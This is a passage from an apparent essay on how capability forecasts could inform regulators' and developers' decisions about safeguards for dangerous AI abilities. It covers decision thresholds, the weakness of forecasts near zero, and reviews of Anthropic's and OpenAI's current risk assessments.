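A regulator who gets a forecast has to decide whether to act on it, for instance by requiring stronger safeguards. Acting on a model that would have failed is a false alarm, which costs money and reduces useful access. Not acting on a model that would have succeeded is a miss. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and p is the chance that the model would succeed. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 99p from not acting and 1 − p from acting. The two are equal at p = 1%, so the regulator should act on any forecast above 1%.

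If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + k). It is 5% when k is 19 and 0.1% when k is 999. For a weapon that could kill many people, a k of 99 may well be too low.

Current forecasts are not precise enough for such thresholds. ADeLe's average calibration error on held-out benchmarks was about four percentage points, which is as large as the gap between 1% and 5%. Forecasts near zero could be much more accurate than average, but evaluators would have to measure this separately, using many safe tasks with very low predicted success rates.

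Uncertainty about a low forecast is a reason to act. A forecast of 0.5% can be at most 0.5 percentage points too high, but it can be far too low. If there is a 90% chance that the forecast is right and a 10% chance that the true figure is 20%, the overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.5%. That is above the 1% threshold, even though the forecast is below it.

Because users can try repeatedly, the threshold must also refer to the whole period of use and not to one attempt.

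### Choosing tests and clearing models

Forecasts are already useful for deciding what to test. An evaluator with time for 20 of 200 proxy tasks could start with those where the model's success is most uncertain, or where an expert disagrees with a demand-based forecast. A poor choice wastes some time, and a few randomly chosen tests would help reveal gaps in the forecasts.

Using forecasts to skip tests is riskier. Suppose an evaluator tests only the tasks with the highest forecasts and assumes the model would fail the rest. To catch most of the tasks the model would pass, the evaluator must also test some that the model would fail. The table shows how many, assuming that the forecast scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

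| AUROC | To catch 90% of successes | To catch 99% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (ADeLe, random items) | 45% of failures | 82% of failures |
| 0.75 (ADeLe, held-out benchmarks) | 63% of failures | 92% of failures |

If a forecast has an AUROC of 0.75, an evaluator who can accept missing only 1% of successes still has to test nearly every task. A forecast of this quality cannot replace the missing result when a task is too dangerous to test.

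Zhou and colleagues suggest that assessors could define safe operating areas and reject tasks in advance when they predict harm or high costs. A hospital could use a model only for tasks it would almost certainly do well. For dangerous tasks, a regulator needs to know where the model would almost certainly fail. An assessor that works well for the hospital could work badly for the regulator, because forecasts that are accurate near 100% may not be accurate near zero.

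A high forecast could still justify precautions, because if it is wrong, the result is only a false alarm. A low forecast should not be a reason to drop precautions that other evidence supports, at least until the method has passed tests on hundreds of independent tasks.

### What developers do now

No developer appears to have published a demand profile for a dangerous task. When developers cannot test a task, they rely mainly on expert judgement, harmless stand-in tasks and caution.

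Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses all three. It distinguishes significant help with known chemical or biological weapons from the ability to replace the scarce experts needed for novel ones. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model crosses the threshold for known weapons, so it applies the safeguards meant for a model that does. It is in effect acting on a fairly low probability, although the card doesn't state one.

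For novel weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model falls short. Specialists rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

In one of the harmless stand-ins, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish general microbiologists' plans from plant specialists' plans. In another, the model designed RNA sequences, and Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people. Anthropic calls success on this task "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences. If a step is necessary, failing it is good evidence that a model would fail the whole task,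 but passing it is much weaker evidence that the model would succeed. Mythos 5.1 matched the top human performers, so this test no longer provides much reassurance.

Anthropic also plans to drop one automated biology test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work. This is an example of the proxy problem, which more testing with the same proxy would not solve.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the conclusion on novel weapons but considers the evidence thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemistry, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings. Panels this small can easily miss a dangerous ability. If one expert in five would have drawn it out, a panel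 of three would include no such expert 51% of the time, and a panel of ten 11% of the time. The review also estimates that the people in the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the result may understate what the model can do.

Anthropic's reasons for its conclusion resemble an informal demand profile. It says that developing a novel weapon requires original ideas, strategic judgement, an accurate reading of the literature and a sense of how precise a plan has to be, and that the model was weak in all four. If evaluators assigned levels to these demands, they could test the argument by checking whether models with the same weaknesses fail at harmless research projects. ADeLe's scales for critical thinking and for knowing what one knows cover some of these demands.

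Fixing numbers in advance would also address a complaint by Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, about the card for Anthropic's next model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons but asks what score would have crossed it. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

Anthropic already uses item response theory in these assessments, though not to forecast success on dangerous tasks. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to track general progress and whether AI is speeding up AI research. Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to assess the same kind of risk in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, because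 the model had reached the top of most of the tests.

OpenAI has also acted before it was certain. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. In August 2026, after tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The following month, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level.

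A forecast would be hard to fit into the rules as they stand. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one way for a model to reach the Critical level is to plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither this definition nor Anthropic's thresholds specify how often a model must succeed, so a developer with a forecast of 3% could argue that the model meets the definition or that it doesn't. Before forecasts can inform such decisions, the frameworks need to state a probability, the number of attempts it covers, and the user and tools it assumes.
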